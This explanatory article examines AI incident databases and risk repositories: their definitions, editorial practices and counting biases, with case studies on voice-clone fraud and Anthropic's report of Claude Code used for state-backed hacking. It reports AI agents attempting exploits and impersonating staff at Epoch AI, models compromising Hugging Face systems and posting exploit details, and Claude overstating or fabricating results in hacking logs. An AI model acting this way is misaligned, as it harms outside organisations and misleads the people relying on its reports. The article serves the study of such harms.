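# AI Incident Databases and Risk Repositories: What They Record, How Misuse Reports Reach Them and What They Can Prove

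## What incidents, hazards, risks and misuse reports are

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an artificial intelligence system allegedly caused harm or came close to causing it. An AI risk repository lists harms that AI could cause, according to published frameworks, whether or not any of them has happened. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain the AI Risk Repository. AI developers also publish misuse reports, which describe people deliberately using an AI system to do harm and are usually based on what the developer's staff found on their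 own service.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several uses for incident information, including preventing repeats of past harms, spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work and pricing insurance. These uses require different kinds of evidence. An engineer can learn from one well-described failure, while an insurer needs to know how often such failures happen.

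### The model from aviation and computer security

The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation and computer security, where people pool records of what went wrong so that others can avoid it. Security researchers publish the software flaws they find, and every user can then install a fix. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that aviation's shared archive combines flight logs with the findings of expert investigators. Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and the database's founders partly credit the industry's self-examination.

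The analogy with aviation is loose. AI incident databases rely mostly on news articles and have no equivalent of a flight log. The 81-fold figure is also a rate, which analysts can calculate because they know how many miles passengers fly. For most AI systems, nobody outside the developer has a comparable number. The two fields also define "incident" differently. In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an "incident" is an event that made an accident much more likely. A cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. The AI Incident Database uses "incident" for both harm and near harm, while the OECD uses it only for harm that has happened.

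### Why "incident", and what the word covers

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, and its maintainers had to decide what to call the entries. Sean McGregor, who heads the Responsible AI Collaborative, compared the possible terms in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), presented in May 2026 at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to McGregor, "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm. "Vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" are "not event-y" because they describe conditions that can exist without anything happening. "Misuse", "crash" and "recall" are too specific. "Incident" requires an event but is broad enough to cover both a car hitting a pedestrian and a fraudster imitating a voice.

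That requirement excluded many submissions. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reported a backlog of submissions about dangers that had not yet produced an event. The database now lists these as "issues".

The AI Incident Database currently defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is "implicated" (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the particular harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause. The definition says "alleged" because the database records public allegations and does not rule on each of them.

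*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which separate incidents from hazards by whether harm has actually happened. An AI incident occurs when the way people develop or use an AI system, or a malfunction in it, "directly or indirectly leads to" injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. Deliberate misuse counts as use, psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss counts as harm to property, so a successful voice-clone fraud fits both the OECD's definition of an incident and the database's.

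Sources disagree on whether a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, is an incident or a hazard. Atherton and McGregor class it as an incident if something outside the AI system prevented the harm, while Perset and Aranda class it as a hazard. For example, scammers used a cloned voice and YouTube footage to impersonate the chief executive of the advertising group WPP, but failed to get any money. The AI Incident Database lists the attempt as Incident 983, but it would be a hazard under the OECD's wording. Wei and Heim include near misses among incidents, and observed that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

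| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| A victim pays after hearing a voice that seems to be cloned | Incident, worded as an allegation | Incident |
| A bank employee stops the victim just before the payment | Incident (near harm) | Hazard, unless the victim's distress counts as harm |
| The AI system's own safeguard contains the danger | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
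| A test finds weak safeguards in voice-cloning products, with no victim | Issue | Hazard, if harm is plausible |

In 2023, for example, scammers imitated an Arizona mother's 15-year-old daughter and demanded a ransom. They came close to getting money, but OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Kidnapping Scam Against Arizona Mother* (2023) treats the mother's emotional distress as harm that had already occurred.

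The two sources count different things as "incidents", so a combined total would mix them. The AI Incident Database's total includes failed attempts, while the OECD's total depends on whether being frightened without losing money counts as harm.

### Risk, and what a count of events leaves out

Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest version multiplies the two, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $15,000 carries an expected loss of $15. An entry in a risk repository usually names the harm without giving a number for its likelihood or severity.

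It is tempting to take the likelihood from an incident database by counting. The trouble, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue, is that a raw count mixes together three separate quantities. In symbols:

N = E × h × s

Here N is the number of recorded events and E is the exposure, the amount of use or contact in which the harm could have occurred. The harm rate h is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and s is the share of those events that ends up in the database. Likelihood corresponds to h, and calculating h from N requires knowing both E and s.

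The same number of recorded incidents can reflect very different levels of risk. Suppose a database holds 100 voice-clone frauds. If scammers made a million cloned calls and the database recorded one fraud in 100, there were 10,000 frauds, and one call in 100 succeeded. If they made 100 million calls and the database recorded half the frauds, there were 200, and one call in 500,000 succeeded. A call in the first case was 5,000 times as likely to succeed as a call in the second. Similarly, if the count doubles from one year to the next, scammers may have made twice as many calls, their calls may have succeeded twice as often, or journalists may have become more interested in the frauds.

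For fraud, both missing numbers are hard to get. Scammers do not disclose their calls, and most people who hang up on one tell nobody. For s, Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggesting that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. If so, there are roughly 20 times as many victims as complaints. The share that reaches an AI incident database is presumably smaller, since the victim must also suspect AI, somebody must publish the story, and a contributor or an automated search must find it.

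An incident count also doesn't measure severity, because each record adds one to the total regardless of how many people were harmed. In the AI Incident Database, Incident 1824 concerns a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million, about US$28 million. Another record concerns a single Florida family.

### Voice-clone fraud in four records

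In one kind of voice-cloning fraud, a caller uses AI to imitate someone the victim loves, claims to be in an emergency and asks for money. The same technique appears as a listed risk, a hazard and an incident, and could, at least in principle, appear in a misuse report.

MIT's repository lists the risk of "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" as category 4.3, within a wider domain for malicious actors and misuse. The compilers claim only that AI could be used for this purpose. One successful fraud using AI is enough to confirm the claim, and no number of years without one would refute it, because the category includes no estimate of how often the harm should occur. A critic could show that the technique is impossible or that the compilers misread the frameworks they drew on, but little else would count against the claim.

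In April 2026 the OECD's monitor picked up an article about software that clones voices or infers illnesses from them. OECD's *AI Voice Analysis and Cloning Pose Privacy and Security Risks* (2026) is a hazard record because the article warned of identity theft but described no case of it. Disputing the label would mean arguing that the harm was implausible, which was untenable by then because the monitor had recorded the Arizona voice-cloning scam three years earlier. The label reflects what the article contained and does not imply that voice-clone fraud had yet to happen.

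A phone scam in July 2025 involved both a completed harm and a near miss. WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), a local television station's story, reports that Sharon Brightwell, of Dover, Florida, took a call from what looked like her daughter's number. A sobbing young woman said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. A man who claimed to be the young woman's lawyer asked for $15,000 in cash as bail, and Brightwell gave the money to a driver who came to the house. The callers then demanded another $30,000. She did not pay it, because her grandson was on the phone to a family friend, who called her with the real daughter on the line.

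The record contains at least three claims: that Brightwell lost the money, that the voice was machine-generated, and that she would not have paid if it hadn't been. Bank records could show whether she lost the money. The second claim is hard to test without a recording of the call or evidence from the callers. The family "believes" the callers built the voice from videos on social media, but WFLA mentions no recording or technical analysis. The third claim is even harder to test, because Brightwell might have fallen for a good human actor. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) points out that the "granny scam", in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, is not new.

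The two databases treat this uncertainty differently. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1217* puts "purportedly" before "AI-cloned voice". OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) presents the cloning as fact, although the monitor's notes on two of the record's articles describe the scam as only "likely" powered by AI. In a similar case in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, wired thousands of dollars to people who claimed to have kidnapped her daughter. Leib's (2026) headline, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, describes the AI as "suspected", while OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026) does not qualify the claim.

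Someone with access to the evidence has to confirm a record like Brightwell's, and it matters who they are and which claim they checked. A bank can confirm a withdrawal without knowing whether the voice was artificial. Neither database provides this confirmation. Atherton and McGregor say they do not rule on individual facts, and OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the organisation does not independently verify the news it collects. Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases as a lower bound on the true total of harm, but for AI-enabled fraud that holds only to the extent that the voices really were artificial.

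OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published misuse reports, but the ones that Mengesha and colleagues describe concern influence operations, phishing and hacking, so the following voice-cloning example is imaginary. Suppose a company that sells voice cloning announced that it had closed an account whose owner had uploaded clips of a young woman and generated tearful pleas for bail money. The company could be quite sure that its software made the voice but not know whether anybody paid. Brightwell knew that money had been paid but could not be sure that software made the voice. The account logs could prove the company's report wrong, but the company holds them, so an outsider would have to take its word or persuade it to share them.

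### Misuse, security events and unintended harm

The term "incident" is so broad that McGregor now urges people to specify which kind they mean. He sorts incidents into security events, in which the AI system is the target; misuse, in which somebody intends harm; and accidents, failures and malfunctions, in which nobody intends harm. Atherton and McGregor give an example of each. It is a security event when an attacker persuades a customer-support chatbot to hand over control of an account. A deepfake scam is misuse even if the software worked as designed. It is a failure when a legal drafting tool invents a precedent and a lawyer files it in court.

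The division matters partly because companies have different reasons to share each kind of record. McGregor observed that they already collaborate on security flaws, which benefits everyone. Accident records would also improve products, but they can support a product-liability suit against the company that kept them, which makes collecting them "politically challenging".

The categories overlap, especially when a company hosts a model on its own servers and gives it guardrails, the rules and filters meant to make it refuse certain requests. If someone gets the model to fulfill a request it is supposed to refuse, McGregor counts the event as a security incident as well as misuse, because the user has got past a barrier.

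Under this rule, a tally of security incidents would make a voice-cloning vendor with no consent check look better than one with a strict check. A scammer who tricks the strict check has committed misuse and breached the product's security, while the same scam on a product without a check is only misuse. Many leading voice-cloning products lacked significant safeguards against fraud in a Consumer Reports test that Axios reported on in March 2025. If the scammer runs downloaded software on a private computer, there is no host to breach, and no company has logs from which to write a misuse report.

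## The AI Incident Database

AI companies hold most of the logs that would show what their systems did, so the AI Incident Database relies on publicly available documents. Most are news articles, and the rest include academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Each document counts as one report, and all reports about the same event share an incident ID number. McGregor put the total at 6,173 reports in May 2026, and incident IDs had passed 1,800 by mid-November.

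### How a document becomes a record

Anyone can submit a document through a form on the website, and giving a name is optional. A minor crash in Japan illustrates what happens after a submission. On November 9, 2026, the city of Toyooka began a trial of an autonomous bus. At 11:31 that morning, the bus swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody aboard was injured. The city, which did not yet know the cause, posted a notice suspending the service.

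The form asks for the document's web address, title, author, publication date and full text. Atherton and McGregor treat this step as preserving evidence, so the submitter may remove advertisements and menus but may not paraphrase or tidy the wording. The submitter also marks the document as describing an incident or an issue and, if the database already covers the event, enters the existing incident ID.

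An editor then decides whether the document belongs in the incident collection. It has to describe a specific event, identify an AI system, show that the system helped cause harm or near harm, and give adequate evidence for all of this. The bus crash passes easily. A chatbot outage normally fails, even if thousands of people complain, unless it leads to something serious, such as interrupted emergency care. An invented citation that a lawyer deletes from a private draft is normally just a product error, but it becomes an incident if the lawyer files it in court.

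Next, the editor searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the new document to it as another report. Lawsuits, recalls and official investigations usually count as later stages of the original event, so if Toyooka publishes its findings on the crash, they should go under Incident 1825. Searching thousands of reports by hand is slow, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would suggest which existing incident a new document belongs to.

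If the event is new, the editor opens an incident ID and writes a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. The editor's title for Incident 1825 describes a bus that "Struck Roadside Stone Wall During Passenger Trial", whereas the city's heading was about suspending a bus service. Incidents originally had no titles. McGregor's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), gave two reasons: descriptions change as people learn more, and companies and non-profits would struggle to agree on the wording.

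Editors also name the system, its developer, its deployer (whoever used or operated it), and the people or institutions it harmed or nearly harmed, each in a separate field. In a voice-clone fraud, the deployer is the scammer and the developer is whoever made the cloning software. Usually only the scammer knows which software it was. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess the developer from the style of the output or from a company's market share. Where a name is missing, editors can enter a class such as "scammers". They also generally enter a class, such as "elderly scam victims", instead of naming private victims.

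These choices affect any tally by company. If editors merge two entries that are spellings of the same firm's name, the firm's count rises without any new incidents. Atherton and McGregor also warn that a high count may reflect a broad range of products or past over-tagging, and does not by itself show that a company is to blame or that its systems are less safe.

Finally, some records are classified using a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the two main ones. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology designed one to classify harms. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which people usually cannot observe directly. The other, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers what the system was for, how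 it worked and what technical fault caused the harm.

When the database held more than 750 incidents, 214 had been classified under the harm taxonomy and 188 under the failure taxonomy. Annotators applying the harm taxonomy still disagreed after several rounds of improving its definitions and examples, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed. The failure taxonomy handles uncertainty more openly, because annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage that supports it. But it fits deepfake scams poorly, because the software in them often does what its user wants. Software now also does some of the classifying.

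### Uncertain dates, repeated events and many victims

The bus hit the wall at a known minute, but other harms have no clear beginning or end. Paeth and colleagues' main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the faulty components entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many families lost children to foster care and took on severe financial burdens.

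The incident date field stores only one date. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the day of the harmful event or, for a longer episode, the day harm first occurred. If neither is available, editors may use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report of harm and, as a last resort, the publication date of the source. Editors can explain their choice in a note. A plot of these dates will therefore mix dates of harm with dates of later events, such as lawsuits.

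A popular chatbot can make the same mistake thousands of times. Editors can group these repeats with the known incident as "variants" instead of opening a new ID for each one. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm.

An editor can call an event a variant, though, only if they know it involved the same system. If the system is unknown in either event, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the two as related incidents instead. Victims of voice-clone fraud seldom learn which software the callers used, so ten nearly identical frauds may produce ten incident IDs, while ten nearly identical errors by a named chatbot may produce one ID with nine variants. Counting incident IDs would then make the frauds look ten times as common as the errors.

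The number of victims has little effect on the number of records. In July 2026 Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images, and the database has one record for all of them, Incident 1585. An editor could equally well have treated the Dutch scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. Some Tesla crashes have their own IDs, while Incident 711 covers a US regulator's investigation following more than a dozen fatal accidents, so one crash could contribute to two records.

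For influence campaigns, Atherton and McGregor explicitly allow this double recording. A campaign can have one ID, and a fake video within it can have its own if the video has a date, victim or consequence worth finding separately. They tell editors not to open a record for every post. Double recording helps readers who want to find either the campaign or the video, but it makes the total number of IDs hard to interpret.

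Some harm is spread so thinly that no individual victim is visible. Incident 348 concerns YouTube recommendations that allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result of the election. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether any single viewer was directly harmed, but they favoured recording such cases because the harm to society could be considerable. The current rules look stricter, since Atherton and McGregor now classify a source as an issue if it presents only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events. A similar study might therefore not become an incident today.

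Better sources would settle only some of these questions. Paeth and colleagues point out that even a developer may lack or have lost the relevant logs. The database's definition of an incident also depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can directly observe. Paeth and colleagues expect these gaps to persist even where the law requires companies to report.

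### What "reportedly" means

Titles in the database often include the words "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". These words mean that an editor found a source making the claim, not that the editor confirmed it.

Atherton and McGregor recommend these words for accusations in the press and for pending lawsuits. When a company admits an event, or a court or regulator formally finds a violation, editors may state it as fact. If a case is settled without an admission, editors should still call the underlying wrongdoing "alleged". If people dispute whether a video is AI-generated, editors should attribute that judgment to someone in the title, and a detection tool's output may not be enough to state it as fact.

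A single title can use different hedging words for different claims. For Incident 1482, a $13,000 extortion scam aimed at a Washington man, the title refers to a "Purported AI-Generated Voice" that "Reportedly Impersonated" his daughter. "Purported" applies to the origin of the voice and "reportedly" to the call itself. The title of Incident 1576, in which a judge sanctioned lawyers, refers to "Court-Identified AI-Generated Citations" without a hedge because the court made the finding.

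The hedges do little to separate strong claims from weak ones because they are so common. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, all but about six have one of these words or a similar one in the title. In Incident 1544, a Waymo robotaxi "reportedly" entered a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. A missing car is much easier to confirm than a cloned voice, but the wording is equally cautious. Readers have to open the attached reports to judge how good the evidence is.

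A small sample suggests that those reports are increasingly worth opening. Of the five newest on the AI Incident Database's home page in mid-November 2026, only one was a news story. The others came from the city of Toyooka, the New York medical institution Weill Cornell Medicine, the research organisation Epoch AI and Slovenia's medical chamber, which warned about a fake advertisement featuring one of its members. Atherton and McGregor encourage editors to use primary documents like these but caution that an institution can be authoritative about what it did and still protect itself over who was responsible. For example, Toyooka's notice is good evidence that the bus hit a wall, but it would be weaker evidence that nobody at the city was at fault.

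### Incident 1828: a victim that could not name the models

Epoch AI's document was about events on its own website. In late October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that builds safety tests for AI, was evaluating AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. The agents interacted with Epoch's staff and website three times, the first time without Epoch's approval or any warning from Trajectory. The database recorded these events as Incident 1828, under a title about agents that attempted "exploits" (attacks on software weaknesses) and impersonated staff.

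Epoch was well placed to establish part of what happened, because its employees had dealt with the agents and a website's operator can normally check which requests reached its server. Neither kind of evidence reliably shows which company's model was behind an agent. Trajectory had described the agents as publicly available frontier models, meaning those among the most capable on the market. Epoch did not name any models or developers, because it "has not independently verified which were involved" and did not want to blame the wrong one.

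The editors had to make several judgments to include the case. A demonstration confined to a laboratory normally counts as an issue, but these agents had reached an outside organisation. An attempted attack on a real target can count as near harm, although Atherton and McGregor say not every blocked probe qualifies. The editors also put three events under one ID, presumably because all three came from Trajectory's evaluations.

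The title contains no "reportedly", which is unusual for an account written by the target. The operator, Trajectory, seems to accept that its agents were involved, since it told Epoch what kind of models they were. The basic event is therefore fairly well established. Trajectory or a model's developer would be better able than Epoch to confirm the missing names.

Leaving out the names was fair to the developers, but it affects how people can use the record. At least two other recent incidents from AI evaluations have titles that identify the models. In Incident 1604, OpenAI models reportedly compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in Incident 1613, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of an exploit on public websites. A search for either developer should find its named incident but would miss Incident 1828, even if one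 of that developer's models was responsible. A ranking of developers by number of incidents would therefore partly measure how often somebody identified the model. Developers can often identify it when the misuse happens on their own service, as Anthropic did for the Claude espionage campaign in Incident 1263.

### One editor finds about half the reports

In a count slightly earlier than McGregor's, Mengesha and colleagues found 5,866 submissions to the database covering 1,460 incidents, or about four per incident. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Most contributors who corresponded with the database said they had happened to come across an article and submitted it. Some set up keyword alerts, or used language models and Google Translate to search the foreign press.

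The work on the AI Incident Database is spread very unevenly among its 123 contributors. In the ranking of submitters on its *About* page, Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, has 3,336 reports, and the next named person, Khoa Lam, has 417. Atherton also opened 902 incidents, well over half the total, against Lam's 93. The page lists only Atherton and McGregor as incident editors, so the person who finds an article is often also one of the two people responsible for reviewing it. This probably makes the records more consistent, but it also means that one person's reading habits, languages and spare time strongly influence what the database contains.

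Incident IDs have been increasing at a faster rate. Atherton's roundups, starting with *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), give the range of new IDs for each three-month period. The last row below is the difference between the latest ID at the end of July and the latest ID on the home page in mid-November.

| Period | New incident IDs | Last ID |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 1253 |
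| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 1361 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 1470 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 1618 |
| August to mid-November 2026 (three and a half months) | 210 | 1828 |

The highest ID number can slightly exceed the number of incidents, because editors retire IDs that duplicate others. More seriously, the periods show when editors added the records, and many of the events are older. According to the incident dates in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), fewer than 60 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 took place in those months, and some went back to 2020 and 2021. The jump from 109 to 148 may therefore partly reflect how much time Atherton had to work through old articles.

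### Fifteen records from Kosovo

Part of the increase in that batch came from a closer search of Kosovo's press. Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, accounts for 15 of the 148 new incidents, or about one in ten. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around the country's election and began reading the local press more closely. He then worked backward through older coverage, looking for incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. The resulting records cover incidents from August 2025 to May 2026.

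Fourteen of the 15 incidents are about politics, and the other is a fake advertisement that used a journalist's likeness to promote a joint treatment. Several of the political incidents are similar. Incident 1515 concerns purportedly AI-generated airport videos from November 2025 in which Kosovars living abroad supported the politician Albin Kurti, and Incident 1516 concerns similar videos from December in which they opposed him. Another editor might have combined the two into one incident.

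Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often AI causes harm in a given country. Ignoring the warning could badly mislead them. For example, Kosovo accounted for 14 of the 25 new incidents that Atherton put in a category for political influence operations. Those 14 made the difference between an apparent increase of more than half over the previous batch, which had 16 incidents in a very similar category, and a drop to 11.

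The figure of 16 isn't a reliable baseline either. Atherton (2026) explained in *AI Incident Roundup* that while compiling the earlier batch, he had been running concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe. The two totals therefore reflect different choices about where to search, and comparing them cannot show whether political deepfakes were becoming more or less common.

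In the formula N = E × h × s, Atherton's search increased s, the share of harmful events that reach the database, for one country. It did not change how many fake videos people had made, so Kosovo may look unusual only because somebody checked. The search was still worth doing, because without it these cases would have been much harder to find outside Kosovo. One reader found 15 cases in a small country's press, which suggests that the database is missing many incidents from other neglected countries.

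### Who runs and pays for the database

McGregor built the database with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of technology companies and civil-society groups, and later helped found the Responsible AI Collaborative to look after it. The Collaborative's board has three voting members: Patrick Hall of George Washington University, Heather Frase, who heads the AI-testing firm Veraitech, and Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, provides substantial support, including four engineers.

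McGregor had expected companies and governments to build their own databases and share the contents. McGregor (2026) concluded in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that, after eight years, this network "has not materialized in the way we hoped". As a result, a small non-profit has to maintain a resource that it says central banks and intergovernmental organisations rely on.

The database became harder to afford as more people used it. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reported more than 400,000 active users in 2025. In November of that year, the site sent out as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole database would require, and in December traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free. McGregor suspected that some of the new users were AI agents. Besides hosting, funding pays for adding and labelling incidents and maintaining the software.

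McGregor doubts that philanthropy is well suited to routine maintenance and wants firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services to support the database long term. Some of these firms already benefit from its audience. When McGregor searched Google for the site's address, companies' advertisements filled the first page of results. In January 2026 he announced a year-long trial in which a small group of independent safety and compliance organisations, led by the company Trustible, would become partners. Partners receive early and guaranteed access to the data, joint branding and "direct input into the development of the database".

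This arrangement creates a potential conflict of interest. A compliance firm can sell its services more easily when AI incidents look numerous and alarming, and partners will have some influence over how the database develops. McGregor's list of benefits does not include a say over which events count as incidents, and outsiders can download the complete database and check the records against the attached reports. They would find it harder to notice a shift in which industries or types of harm the editors research. As the Kosovo records show, such a shift can change the totals considerably even when every record follows the rules.

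## The Claude espionage report of 2025 and how misuse reports reach the databases

AI developers can see some misuse that nobody else can. A company that finds hackers in its network may never learn that they were using a language model, but the model's developer normally has a record of what they asked it to do. The public therefore tends to learn of such cases first from the developer's own report. In the best-known example, Anthropic announced on November 13, 2025, that spies had used Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, to break into other organisations' computers.

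### What Anthropic saw and what it inferred

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse of its Claude models, detected what looked like a large hacking operation. Over the next ten days, the team investigated the operation's extent and closed accounts as it found them. Anthropic published its conclusions in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and judges to be Chinese state-sponsored, had targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A "handful" of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

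Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude. Its logs are much better evidence for some of these conclusions than for others. They should leave little doubt that someone used Claude for hacking, because they include the requests themselves.

The figure of 80 to 90% is harder to interpret, because the logs contain little about work that people did elsewhere. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, which came too fast for a person to be making each one. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that the hardest part was building the software framework that gave Claude its tasks, and that people built it. Anthropic nevertheless put the human share of "total effort" at 10 to 20%, which seems to leave the framework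 out. Klein's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people is easier to picture.

The logs are poor evidence of whether an intrusion worked, because Anthropic found that Claude's statements in them often overstated its results and were sometimes made up. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. Anthropic wrote that it had "validated" the successful intrusions but did not explain how. It also notified affected organisations, whose systems would contain the best evidence.

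Attributing the campaign to the Chinese state required still more inference. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that it chose targets China's Ministry of State Security would want. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein had other evidence that he could not disclose, but the evidence he did disclose is circumstantial. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected Chinese state hackers to use a private model instead of an American company's closely watched one, and speculated that they wanted someone to notice.

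### One account in three databases

The campaign became Incident 1263 in the AI Incident Database, whose page on the alleged attackers, *GTG-1002*, shows 34 reports attached to the incident. Nearly every claim in the description is qualified with "reportedly", "purported" or "allegedly". According to the editor's notes, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Incident Database*, the incident date is the day Anthropic published its findings, so a chart of incident dates would place the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it. The record lists the deployer under three names, "GTG-1002" and two generic descriptions, so a careless tally could count one group as three.

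Many of the thirty-four reports retell the same announcement, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Inc.'s *Anthropic Has Some Key Advice for Businesses* (2025) attributes almost every detail to Anthropic. It mainly adds Anthropic's statement to *The Wall Street Journal* that the US government's systems had not been successfully infiltrated, and a social media post by an Anthropic employee. Some outlets dropped the attribution from their headlines. AI News' *Anthropic details cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI* (2025) names Anthropic as the source, while TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* (2025) presents the same account as fact.

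The OECD's monitor collects news automatically, and *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* lists at least 31 articles from November 13 and 14. They include Anthropic's own announcement, a BBC story listed twice (once through Yahoo), and three articles on a different subject, political bias in Claude. The AI-generated summary describes the attacks as fact. The monitor's note on one article mentions that some experts were skeptical but still classifies the event as an incident because of the reported intrusions.

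MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' techniques that security teams use as a common vocabulary. It lists the episode as campaign C0062. MITRE breaks the campaign down into 26 technique entries, which helps defenders compare it with others. The entries all cite the same reference and closely follow Anthropic's full report. MITRE is a little more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, saying the group has a "likely China nexus".

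All three records make the campaign easier to find and classify, but they add almost no evidence that it happened as Anthropic described. Suppose any one account has a one-in-five chance of being wrong on some point. If two investigators with separate evidence make mistakes independently, both will be wrong on that point about one time in 25. Thirty-four retellings of a single account will still be wrong one time in five, because they repeat whatever mistake it contains.

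Retelling can also introduce errors. Several accounts differ from Anthropic's full report, including the *GTG-1002* entry on the malware reference site Malpedia and an early version of Anthropic's announcement quoted on the link blog skybrian-links.

| Anthropic's full report | Another account |
|---|---|
| The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful | CyberScoop: Anthropic said the group had breached at least 30 |
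| Claude carried out several operations per second at its busiest | Announcement quoted by skybrian-links: thousands of requests per second |
| The targets were in technology, finance, chemicals and government | Malpedia: the group focused on military and energy data |
| Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and gave no starting date | Malpedia: the campaign lasted 18 months |
| Claude's false claims forced the group to check its results | Inc.: the false claims foiled some of the attacks |
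| No mention of extortion | OECD's note on one article: the hackers attempted extortion |

The speeds differ by a factor of roughly a thousand, and in that case the mistake was in Anthropic's own announcement. The mention of extortion may have come from Anthropic's earlier misuse report, published in August 2025.

### What security researchers doubted

Skepticism began within a day of the announcement, mostly over the absence of indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of files, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained on LinkedIn that the report contained none and that existing security products could detect the tools it described. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes another researcher, Daniel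 Card, who dismissed the announcement as "marketing guff". Anthropic did not answer the outlet's technical questions. The AI Incident Database attached this article to Incident 1263, so readers can find the objections among the incident's reports, although its short description does not mention them.

Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to publish them. Sharing them may have helped defenders at those organizations, but it did not help outsiders check the account.

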